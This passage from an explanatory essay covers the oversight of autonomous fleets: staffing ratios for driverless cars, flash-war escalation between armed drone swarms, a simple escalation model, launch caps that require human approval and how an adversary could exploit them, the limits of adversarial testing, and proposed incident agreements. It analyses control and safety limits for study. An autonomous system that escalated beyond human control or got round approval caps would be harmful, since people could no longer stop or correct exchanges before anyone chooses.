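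Such a ratio is easy to check and protects against overload whatever the cause. It is also expensive, and a company whose cars rarely need help would pay most of its staff to wait. An alternative is to require enough capacity to pass a drill, which would reward a company for building cars that need less help. Neither rule would help much if the cars lost their connection to the staff, as may have happened in Wuhan.

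The pause in new permits after the Wuhan stall worked as a temporary limit on fleet size, but it applied to companies whether or not they could have coped with a failed server.

### Armed fleets that meet an opponent's

A hospital can invite another company to bring its robots for a joint test, but an army can't do this with an enemy's drones. Each side keeps its policies secret and gains by behaving in ways the other has not prepared for. The racing drone that crashed three times near an erratic opponent had happened to meet behaviour unlike that of its training partners, whereas an enemy in war would try to behave that way on purpose.

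Winfield and colleagues cite a forecast that armed forces will use swarms to gather information and support missions by 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian forces were already attacking with small groups of drones that coordinated their strikes among themselves.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the Center for a New American Security, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that such systems could escalate a conflict that neither side wants. He calls the extreme case a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send US share prices into a plunge that largely reversed within about half an hour. Trading programs had reacted to one another faster than people could understand what was happening. An exchange can suspend trading when this happens, but no outside authority can pause a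 battle in the same way.

A simple model shows why neither side can rule out escalation by testing its own fleet. Suppose side A answers every attack with 0.9 times as many drones as the attack used. When A tests its fleet against a copy of itself, every exchange dies out. But if side B answers with 1.2 times as many, each full round between them multiplies the size of the attacks by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 30 rounds the attacks are ten times as large, and if a round takes four seconds, that happens in two minutes. A can't predict this from its own tests because escalation depends on the product of the two ratios, and A knows only its own.

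Side A can still set a limit that holds whatever B does. Suppose its swarm may not launch more than 20 drones in an hour without a person's approval. If B attacks with ten drones, A's swarm can reply in kind twice before it has to wait. A designer can prove that the swarm obeys this limit without knowing B's policy. The limit does not prevent B from attacking, though, and if B learns of it, B can provoke two replies and then launch its main attack while A's swarm waits for approval. Caution delays a hospital robot only a little, but it can lose a battle, so commanders have a reason to raise or remove the limit.

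Critics of the flash-war argument argue that governments may react more calmly to the loss of a machine than to the loss of a crew. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that the expected deaths would not have been proportionate. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players retaliated less strongly after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. This is good evidence about crises in which people choose the response, but it does not address Scharre's concern about exchanges that end before anyone can choose.

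*Swarm Robotics*, a 2020 report by Merel Ekelhof and Giacomo Persi Paoli for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains that people would direct a swarm as a whole, because nobody could steer each robot in a large one. They would exercise much of their control before launch, for example by setting the task, the area and the conditions for using force. A safety filter can enforce some of these decisions, such as a boundary that no drone may cross. It can't enforce a condition that depends on whether an approaching aircraft intends to attack, because no sensor reliably measures intent.

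The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers can meet this requirement only with stand-ins, such as colleagues playing the enemy. A varied set of stand-ins may reveal many weaknesses, but testers cannot know how closely any of them resembles the real opponent. Even 3,000 trials without a failure would therefore not support a claim that the failure rate in battle is below 0.1%.

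Rivals can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on how their machines will behave when they meet. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for warships and aircraft operating close to each other. Michael Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could, for instance, specify how a drone will respond if another comes too close. Each side could then test its fleet against the agreed behaviour without seeing the other's software, although the tests would be reliable only to the extent that the other side kept to the agreement.
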